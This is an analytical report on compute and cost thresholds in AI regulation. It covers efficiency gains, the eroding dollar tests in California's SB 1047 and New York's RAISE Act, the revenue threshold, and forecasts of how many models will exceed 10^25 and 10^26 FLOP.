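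An estimate of how capable a model below a compute threshold can be should include these gains in A(t), at least for users who can pay for the longer answers. The estimates that cover only pretraining are therefore too low for this purpose, and they may also be out of date. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But some of the faster rise could come from extra computing in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't prove that efficiency is growing more than twice as fast.

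### Gains that depend on scale

The formulas so far assume that a better method saves every developer the same proportion of computing. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function, f(C). A developer with the new method needs C / f(C) operations to match a model that took C operations with the old one. If f(C) rises with C, large developers save a larger proportion.

Suppose a new method saves a factor of 10 on a run that used to take 10^26 operations, and that the saving halves each time the run gets ten times smaller.

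| Old requirement | Saving | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 | 10^25 |
| 10^25 | 5 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 | 2.5 | 4 × 10^23 |

A study of the largest models would show a tenfold gain, but a developer limited to 4 × 10^23 operations would get only a quarter of that. The contrast is much larger in Gundlach and colleagues' own results. They calculate a 3,360-fold gain since 2012 for large runs of 2023, but the gain for runs of about 10^16 FLOP might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

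A training run just below 10^25 FLOP is still hundreds of times larger than the 2023 run in that calculation, so its developer should get most of the gain that the leading developers get. The most capable models below the threshold would then improve about as fast as the frontier estimates imply. Models far below it may improve more slowly. The earlier five-year example, in which a run of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP came to match one of 10^26, assumed that the full saving still applied to a run that small.

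Barnett (2026) cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold efficiency gains in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett warns that such gains could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. If savings shrink with scale, that point is further away than a constant rate suggests.

Better data may instead help small models most. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection does, because large models have room for lower-quality material too. Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers of smaller models were more efficient. Microsoft, the most efficient developer in their sample, got about 60 times as much out of its computing as the typical small developer. Its Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data. A small developer that can train on a larger model's outputs may therefore get much more out of its computing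 than one that trains from scratch on public text.

Scale also affects who can make the discoveries. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers describe their literature review, which found that the largest historical advances took a lot of computing to develop and test. If that remains true, efficiency gains depend partly on training runs continuing to grow, and a long chip shortage would slow A(t) as well as the growth in compute.

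Extending a past trend is also risky because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with one efficient modern feature. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A regulator who takes a rate from a study with a 2012 baseline could therefore project future savings from gains that developers have already made.

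### The price of using a model

Reports that AI gets ten times cheaper every year usually refer to the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what customers paid to run models through three benchmarks in 2024 and 2025. For a given score, the price fell five- to tenfold a year. The decline was about 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a science benchmark and 1.7-fold for the lowest. These declines partly reflect cheaper hardware and competition between providers. After adjusting for both, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms.

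That is close to the 2024 estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents the two figures as nearly agreeing, along with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But developers can use more computing in training to reduce the computing needed to run a model. The computing needed to produce each token depends mainly on the number of parameters, while training compute depends on parameters times tokens. A developer who halves the parameters and trains on four times as many tokens doubles the training compute and roughly halves the computing needed for each answer. Patel and Han report that leading developers train some models on up to 100 times more data than would minimise training compute, to make them cheaper to run. Prices for users can therefore fall quickly while training compute rises towards a threshold or past it.

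### Low, central and high rates

The rate that matters for a compute threshold is the annual fall in countable training operations needed for a given performance, by any means the rule allows, for models close to the threshold. None of the studies measures exactly this. The evidence supports three rates:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual gain in efficiency | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Time in which the computing needed halves | 12 months | 4.6 months | 2.8 months |
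| FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^26 FLOP model | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The low rate is close to what Gundlach and colleagues calculate for large runs, and to the bottom of the 2024 estimate's original range. It would be right if most recent gains came from preparing models for benchmarks, or if progress slowed as the growth of training runs slowed. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold is lower still, but their runs were too small to provide much evidence about models near 10^25 FLOP.

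The central rate is the main result of the 2025 benchmark study. It lies between the threefold estimate, which leaves out post-training, and Ho's best guess of about tenfold for all training, which has an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. A rate well above threefold would also help explain how Anthropic could train most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as it disclosed in December.

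The high rate is Scher's overall estimate, and the benchmark study produces the same rate when k comes from Llama 3.1. It describes how fast followers can match a known result when they can distil and use long answers. The 57-fold average depends too heavily on one steep line to be used as a forecast.

The central and high rates are more credible over two years than over ten. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, would have brought a millionfold gain, which Ho finds hard to believe given how similar the two designs are. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad exam benchmark, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. For forecasts of five years or more, the most likely rate is therefore probably somewhat below sixfold a year.

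## What a fixed dollar threshold covers over time

California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Neither cost test is law today. But the drafters defined the cost precisely enough to work out which models each test would have exempted, and how those exemptions would have shifted as compute rental prices changed.

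The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to calculate training costs "using the average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used nearly the same formula but specified published US prices and counted only the final training run. Under both texts, a developer would have multiplied its chip-hours by a market rental price, regardless of what it actually paid.

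### The price of 10^26 operations

A training run of F operations takes F / (3,600 × H × U) chip-hours, where H is the chip's peak speed in operations per second and U is utilization. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70.2 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price of a one-year contract in late 2024, the run costs $140 million. If the price falls below $1.42, the run costs less than $100 million, and a developer can cross the compute threshold without meeting the cost test.

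The break-even rent is higher for faster chips and shorter number formats. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and both chips double their peak speed in 8-bit. The last column of the table uses EconoTimes rents of $2.74 for an H100 in mid-October 2026 and $9.52 for a B200 in late November.

| Chip and format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even rent per hour | Cost at autumn 2026 rents |
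|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70.2 million | $1.42 | $192 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35.1 million | $2.85 | $96 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 30.5 million | $3.28 | $291 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15.3 million | $6.55 | $145 million |

The same number of operations can thus cost from $96 million to $291 million, and only the 8-bit run on H100s falls outside the cost test. That assumes utilization stays at 40 percent. If it drops to 30 percent in the 8-bit format, which is plausible, the run costs $128 million and the test covers it.

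Some estimates from the time were lower. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $70 million to $100 million. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit precision, that implies an H100 rent of $1.00 to $1.42 an hour, less than even the cheaper one-year contracts of October 2025. On Clark's estimate, as on Heim and Koessler's similar one, the cost test would have determined coverage from the outset.

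### When the cost test takes over

An analyst in late 2024 could have projected from the $140 million figure when the cost of 10^26 operations would fall to $100 million. The date would have been mid-2028 at the low rate of price-performance improvement (a factor of 1.10 a year), around the start of 2026 at the central rate (1.35), and autumn 2025 at the high rate (1.50).

For H100s at 40 percent utilization, the cost of the run never fell below the dollar threshold. The middle of the one-year price range bottomed out at $1.70 in October 2025, which still put the run at $119 million, and then the shortage pushed rents back up. At 50 percent utilization, the same rent puts the run at $95 million, so the cost test would have been the binding one for a few months.

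On the B200, the cost of 10^26 operations in 16-bit crossed $100 million within six weeks. It was about $71 million at the chip's spot price of $2.31 in early March 2026, and $151 million at the mid-April price of $4.95. Because both texts fixed the price at the start of training, a developer who began in early March would have been exempt, but one who began the same run in mid-April would not. Developers would probably have paid a contract price rather than the spot price, but neither text specified which to use.

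If we start instead from about $200 million, close to the cost on H100s in autumn 2026, the next crossing comes in spring 2029 at the central rate. It would come sooner if the shortage ended. For 8-bit training, the H100 figure in the table suggests that some cases would already depend on the cost test.

Once a training run at the compute threshold costs less than the dollar threshold, lowering the compute threshold brings no more models under the rule. SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the 10^26 compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 to cover more efficient models, a 16-bit run of that size on H100s would still have been exempt, because it costs $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

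### Adjusting for general inflation

SB 1047 provided for one change to its dollar amounts, which would have risen each year from January 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

Indexing the threshold to consumer prices moves it the wrong way if the aim is to keep it equal to a fixed amount of computing. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations, consumer prices rise 3 percent a year, and price-performance improves at the central rate. After five years, the indexed threshold is $116 million, which buys 5.2 × 10^26 operations. Without indexing, it would still be $100 million, which would buy 4.5 × 10^26. To stay equal to 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to fall to $22 million.

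Indexing a dollar threshold to inflation therefore makes a large problem slightly worse. At these rates, it adds about a tenth to the annual drift that cheaper computing already causes. New York's drafters left out an inflation adjustment, which made their threshold slightly stricter in real terms each year, but that 3 percent effect is small next to the 26 percent annual fall in the price of an operation.

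Indexing the threshold to consumer prices is reasonable if the aim is to protect small companies. The bill's findings mention keeping AI innovation open to academic researchers and startups. A company that couldn't afford a $100 million project in 2024 still can't afford one of the same real size in 2029, and the index would have kept it exempt. But by then the exemption would have covered much larger training runs, so one dollar amount can't both track what a small company can afford and mark a fixed level of computing.

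### Which costs and which prices

Using market rents makes the threshold easier to enforce, because a regulator can check the calculation from chip-hours and public prices without examining a developer's accounts. It also treats owners and renters alike, even though their costs differ. An H100 in a complete server costs about $40,555. Spread over four years of 8,000 hours each, that is $1.27 an hour, or $89 million for 10^26 operations in 16-bit, excluding electricity and buildings. The statutory calculation at the October 2026 rent gives $192 million for the same run.

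The choice of market price matters more. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes separate series of B200 rental prices for spot access, one-year contracts and two-year contracts. California's phrase "average market prices" could include all of them. New York's "published" prices suggest advertised rates. For H100s in mid-October 2026, the median advertised rate was $3.53, compared with $2.74 in transactions. An 8-bit run on H100s would have cost $124 million at the advertised rate and $96 million at the transaction price, so with identical thresholds, New York would have covered the model and California arguably would not have.

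Long contracts widen the gap between average market prices and what developers pay. In October 2025, SemiAnalysis' composite price for an H100 was $2.84 an hour, and the midpoint of its range for one-year contracts was $1.70. A 16-bit training run of 10^26 operations at 50 percent utilization would have cost $160 million at the composite price and $95 million at the one-year price. Developers of the largest models usually sign contracts of several years, so an average dominated by on-demand prices would overstate their costs. Using that average would make the rules more likely to cover them, which may be what a legislature wants, but the texts left the choice of price to the developer's own reasonable assessment.

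New York's threshold counted only the "final training run," which excluded failed runs and experiments that can be expensive. Scharre estimated that the final run of a leading model in early 2024 cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the full cost to around $100 million. SB 1047 did not explicitly mention experiments.

The limit may also have excluded some models trained in several stages. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, half in pretraining and half in reinforcement learning. On H100s at $2 an hour, each half costs $84 million, for a total of $168 million. If "final training run" means only the last stage, the model meets the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. A court might well have read the phrase to include both stages, but the ambiguity matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing.

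### Fine-tuning and distillation

SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, that many operations cost $42 million, so the dollar threshold would have had no effect until the rent fell to about 47 cents. At the central rate, that would take almost five years. In the main pair of thresholds, the dollar threshold would have taken effect after the rent fell by only about 30 percent.

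The $10 million threshold also appeared in the definition of a "covered model derivative", a category for modified copies of a covered model, where it seems to have left a gap. A fine-tuned copy qualified if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, since most fine-tuning is cheap. Falling prices would have moved more copies into the gap.

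An earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill covered every model distilled from a frontier model, whatever it cost. The version that passed covered a distilled model only if its own computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using 2.8 × 10^24 operations, for about $3.9 million. The $5 million threshold would then exempt distilled models as capable as those that originally met the $100 million test.

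A further condition weakened the distillation rule from the start. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model met this condition, because a single such model cost that much. But a company that only distilled other companies' models, at $6 million each, would have had to make 17 distilled models before any duty applied. In practice the $5 million threshold would mostly have applied to companies that also trained the largest models themselves.

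### Why New York dropped its cost tests

The available record contains no evidence that anyone in New York rejected the cost tests because they would erode. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, which has no cost test. Legislators then negotiated some of their own provisions back in, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The sponsors did not get others they wanted, including the test based on computing cost.

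In her memorandum, Hochul objected more generally to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her at greater length, and the next part of the quotation concerns standardised criteria for developers' safety frameworks, not the cost of training. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because it reduced the differences between state laws. The cost tests most likely disappeared along with most of the original text when the governor chose California's law as the starting point.

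### Two forecasts from 2024

Unlike the worked example, which fixes the number of operations, two forecasts from 2024 fix the level of capability and estimate how much a developer would have to spend to reproduce it. That cost determines how soon capable models fall below a cost threshold.

In March 2024, Scharre forecast a roughly 1,000-fold fall in cost over five years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, gives the cost of matching a model at the 10^26 threshold as over $150 million in 2024, $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. It takes these figures from Scharre's report, so its agreement with Scharre's forecast adds no evidence.

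At Scharre's rates, by December 2026, two and three-quarter years later, the price of an operation should have fallen 2.5-fold and the number of operations needed 15-fold. Matching a model that cost $155 million in 2024 would then cost about $4 million.

The first part of the forecast was wrong for developers who rent chips. At the October 2026 rental price, 10^26 operations on H100s cost $154 million at 50 percent utilization and $192 million at 40 percent, which is not meaningfully lower than the 2024 figure. Developers who bought chips did better, because the speed per dollar of new chips rose by 40 to 50 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

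The second part was probably too cautious. Scharre assumed that training efficiency would grow about 2.7-fold a year, but later evidence supports a central estimate of sixfold and a low estimate of twofold. If the price of an operation has not fallen, matching the 2024 model would now cost $23 million at the low rate and about $1.1 million at the central one. The two errors partly cancel, and the $4 million forecast is within that range. On the same assumptions, the cost would reach $1 million between January 2027 and mid-2031, so the 2028 date in *Certified Safe* is still reasonable.

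Nobody can check the forecast directly, because no 10^26 FLOP model existed when Scharre made it, but two of Alibaba's Qwen models allow a comparison at a smaller scale. At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, the computing for the first would cost about $12 million, and the computing for its better successor, seven and a half months later, would cost $1.1 million. At Scharre's rates, the cost would have fallen by a little more than half in that time. But this is one favourable pair, and some of the successor's scores may be due to longer answers or to training aimed at the benchmarks.

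*Certified Safe* also draws a wrong conclusion from its figures. It argues that a regulator who leaves the threshold at 10^26 operations will end up regulating anyone with a few chips, since a chip costs about $30,000 and a capable model will soon cost less than $100,000 to train. But most of the fall in training cost comes from using fewer operations, and the rule doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to cross the threshold. The argument does hold for a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because the rule would then reach very small developers.

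### The $500 million revenue threshold

Cheaper computing has no direct effect on the revenue threshold that replaced New York's cost test. The threshold still erodes, because the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not adjust it for inflation, and because more developers pass it as AI sales grow.

A company whose annual revenue starts at R and grows by a factor of g each year reaches the $500 million threshold after ln($500 million / R) / ln g years. Starting from $50 million, that takes 3.3 years if revenue doubles annually and 2.1 years if it triples. Inflation has a much smaller effect, since at 3 percent a year, $500 million in five years will be worth about $431 million in today's money. When prices for using models fall, companies reach the threshold later, because a developer's revenue grows only if its customers increase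 their use faster than prices fall.

Using the previous year's revenue adds a delay. If a developer's revenue triples from $400 million in 2026 to $1.2 billion in 2027, the heavier duties begin only in January 2028. In New York these include publishing a safety framework, regularly summarizing the risks from models the company uses internally, and paying a share of the oversight office's running costs.

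Revenue is also a poor measure of how much AI a company develops. The definition counts all of a company's sales, so a large retailer that trained its first 10^26 FLOP model would take on the heavier duties at once. City & State points out that the abandoned cost test would have covered well-funded labs with little or no revenue, and Chinese developers, which tend to earn less.

To be a "large frontier developer", a company needs both $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The compute condition gets easier to meet as training gets cheaper. At $140 million, a training run of that size costs 28 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. After five years of cost declines at the central rate, it costs $31 million, or 6 percent. More companies with $500 million in revenue could then afford to train a frontier model, including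 many whose main business isn't AI.

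## How many models cross a fixed compute threshold

As training budgets grow and computing gets cheaper, more models are trained with over 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Two research teams forecast the numbers in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

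### How the forecasts work

Kumar and Manning project the total compute that developers will use for training each year. They divide each year's total among individual models, using the sizes of past models to estimate the shares of the largest run and the smaller ones, and then count the models above each threshold. Their 90 percent confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also model thresholds set relative to the largest run, which cover a much steadier number of models each year.

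Epoch AI starts with the largest training run instead. Its calculation amounts to the Commission's hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U. It finds the number of chips, N, by dividing the investment in the computing cluster by the cost per chip, including servers and networking. In early 2025 the leading clusters cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's range, that buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days at 40 percent utilization gives 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3.

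The next step is to estimate how the other models compare with the largest. Epoch AI divides the training compute of each model from 2010 to 2024 by that of the largest run at the time. It adjusts the distribution of these fractions to match the number of models it expects within a factor of ten of the largest. For each year, it then draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to release, and counts those above the threshold. Three of the inputs differ between scenarios.

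| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario is slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI describes it as continuing 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, which would require investment to triple each year. But investment in the scenario grows only about 2.3-fold a year, from $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Epoch AI had lowered the 2030 figure from roughly $300 billion after finding that its first version implied too much electricity use. The revised scenario still needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, half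 of the AI data-centre capacity Epoch AI expected worldwide by then.

The pace at which chips get cheaper accounts for little of the uncertainty in these counts. Epoch AI's plausible values for hardware efficiency and for run length span a factor of 3 to 10, while its values for investment in 2030 span a factor of about 300. The number of models above 10^26 therefore depends much more on how many companies invest and how much they spend than on whether price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 a year.

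The two forecasts are closer to each other than their headline numbers are. Epoch AI's median forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028, and Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 about a year later. Interpolating Epoch AI's figures gives roughly 137 models by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval but near the top.

### Why the count accelerates

Most models use much less training compute than the largest models of their time. A threshold set at the frontier therefore covers only a few models at first, but as the largest training runs grow, it ends up within the range of compute that many developers use.

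Suppose developers release 30 large models every year. Two are within a factor of 3.2 of the largest run in training compute, four are in the next band down (between 3.2 and 10 times smaller), and the three bands below that contain six, eight and ten. Each year's runs use 3.2 times as much compute as the previous year's, so a fixed threshold drops by one band a year relative to the largest run.

| Year | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold | New models above the threshold | Total so far |
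|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 320 | 30 | 70 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |

The total number of models above the threshold grows from 2 to 70 in four years, even though developers never release more than 30 models a year. By year 5 every new model is above the threshold, so the number added each year can rise only if developers release more models. Epoch AI's forecast similarly depends most in the first years on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest run, but by 2030 that hardly matters and the total number of models matters more.

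Many models have already crossed lower thresholds. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted those above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose, in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first to cross it, in 2017. Developers released 21 such models in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The total reached 81 by the end of March 2024, and another 86 models may have qualified but lacked confirmed training details. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more.

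### What the forecasts count as a model

Both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations or had more than a million monthly users. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific estimate of their training compute.

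That matters for the later years of the forecast. By 2030, if the largest runs keep growing, 10^26 will be two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, about as far below as 10^23 was in 2025. Epoch AI warns that at that distance the true number of models could be four or more times its projection, so there might be 800 or more models where it projects "over 200". Kumar and Manning divide all training compute among models, so in principle they count every model, though they still base the sizes on notable ones.

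Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run above the threshold. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch counts the two as one. This method is fairly close to the Commission's rules on modified models. A regulator that wanted a separate filing for every released variant would receive many more filings than the number of models Epoch counts.

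### What had happened by late 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is the most complete public tally. It has 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceeded it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, which would require another 132 in about three and a half years, or 38 a year. The average from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-2025 was about 15 a year, so the pace would have to rise about two and a half times. That is plausible if the acceleration in the example applies.

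The list also includes some models that a stricter count might leave out. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are built on an existing frontier model. If that base model is already on the list, counting only base models would make the total smaller.

Only two of the 33 models, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. Epoch AI's median forecast was about 10 such models by the start of 2026. Rahman and colleagues had calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, but the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

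Only scattered figures are available for 2026. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said in December that outsiders had overestimated its training compute and that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). So only a handful of models, not 30, are publicly known to be above 10^26.

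Many other models may have crossed the threshold without anyone outside the company knowing. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that half of the models in Our World in Data's chart of training compute had no estimate, and almost none of the leading models of the past year had one. Still, Anthropic is one of the most active frontier developers, and a forecast of 30 would be hard to reach if most of its new models don't count toward it. A total closer to the conservative scenario's 10 seems more likely, though that is a guess from very incomplete data.

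Some of the inputs also grew more slowly than the forecasters assumed. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the number of notable models with known training compute rises 18 percent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's database, shows 119 notable models of all kinds released in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Part of the decline probably reflects a delay in counting recent models, because a model can take years to gather 1,000 citations. But if the number really has stopped growing, the conservative scenario is again the better forecast.

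Kumar and Manning's model assumes that computing grows 4.1-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over four years the difference compounds to a factor of 2.4. The comparison is rough because companies also use these chips to run models, and the share used for training can change.

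Developers may also have become less eager to increase the size of their largest training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that more pretraining no longer brought enough improvement. The disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support those reports. The article nonetheless concluded that the race to scale up pretraining wasn't over, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests that conclusion was right.

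Epoch AI tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024 with an average error of 5. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These results offer limited reassurance because very few models were above the highest thresholds in 2024, so an error of 5 could be as large as the actual count. The test also extrapolated training compute directly and left out investment and chip prices, which the actual forecast depends on.

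### Estimating compute from outside

Most of the figures in these tallies are estimates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute with the Commission's two formulas if the developer reveals enough about the model's size and data, or about the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the hardware method to iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI said took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30 percent utilization, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Such an estimate can be off by a factor of four if the number format is unknown.

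Sometimes the only basis for estimating a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Any error in the assumed price of compute leads directly to an error in such an estimate.

If there is no such information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve through models whose training compute is known, reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, it hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of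 about 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold of 10^25.

Epoch AI considers a "confident" entry in its database accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 30.

Benchmark estimates also tend to become too high as training methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the compute of a typical model from this year sixfold. For this reason, Epoch AI limits its curves to relatively efficient models, and it declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmarks because the model was newer than the others.

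### If the estimates are too high

If every estimate is too high by a factor of k, the true number of models above a threshold F is the number whose estimates exceed k × F. When training compute grows by a factor of g a year, the true count lags behind the estimated one by about

t = ln k / ln g

years. At Epoch AI's 4.6-fold growth, an error of 2.2 delays the count by six months, an error of 10 by a year and a half, and an error of 30 by a little over two years. A constant error thus postpones the crowding above the threshold but doesn't prevent it. An error that gets larger each year is more serious, because the growth rate itself is then too high, and so is every forecast that extrapolates it.

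Epoch AI marks nine of the 33 estimates on its list as high-precision. If the other numerical estimates are all 2.5 times too high, eight models, about a quarter of the list, drop below 10^25, including GPT-4. Of the 25 that remain, eight have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. One of the two models above 10^26, Claude Opus 4, also drops below that threshold, leaving only Grok 3.

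The count could also be too low. If all 22 uncertain models were above 10^25, the total would be 55.

### From models to developers

The laws place their duties on companies, and only twelve companies developed the 33 models. OpenAI developed eight, Google six, Anthropic five, and Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu two each. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia developed one each. With the 2.5-fold correction, Aramco and Mistral would drop out, leaving ten companies.

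The 33 models came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, Epoch AI's 30 models above 10^26 would belong to about 11 developers, Kumar and Manning's 165 above 10^25 to about 60, and Epoch AI's 235 above 10^26 in 2030 to about 85. The later developer counts are probably too high. The model counts are cumulative, so one company that releases two large models a year adds ten in five years. Releases are also concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba producing 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

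New developers will still arrive, because training a model at a fixed compute threshold takes a shrinking share of a company's budget. But in the American states, the heaviest duties apply only to companies that also have at least $500 million in annual revenue, which will exclude many of the smaller newcomers. The European Union has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, and its compute threshold is a tenth as high, so the number of covered companies should grow faster there.

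### Would regulators be overloaded?

Epoch AI concludes that regulators would soon need either much more capacity or a threshold that rises over time. The growth in its forecast is steep enough to take this seriously, but a cumulative count exaggerates the work because regulators mostly deal with new models and developers retire old ones. In the median scenario, the cumulative number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 two years later, an average of about 78 new models a year.

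Whether 78 is too many depends on what officials do with each model. If they only read the developer's report and ask follow-up questions, and this takes one person six weeks per model, ten or eleven people could handle the year's models. If they run their own tests, and each model takes five person-years, they need about 390 people. (Both workloads are invented.) California's law mainly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, so its workload is closer to the first case. Much of that workload also depends on the number of companies, because a developer can use one safety framework for several models.

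Growth in the number of models above the threshold creates more work under the European system, because providers can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk that applies above 10^25 FLOP. As frontier models use more compute and move further past that threshold, more providers will have a good case, and officials will have to examine each one. Officials could reduce the work by deciding easy cases quickly or by assessing similar models together.

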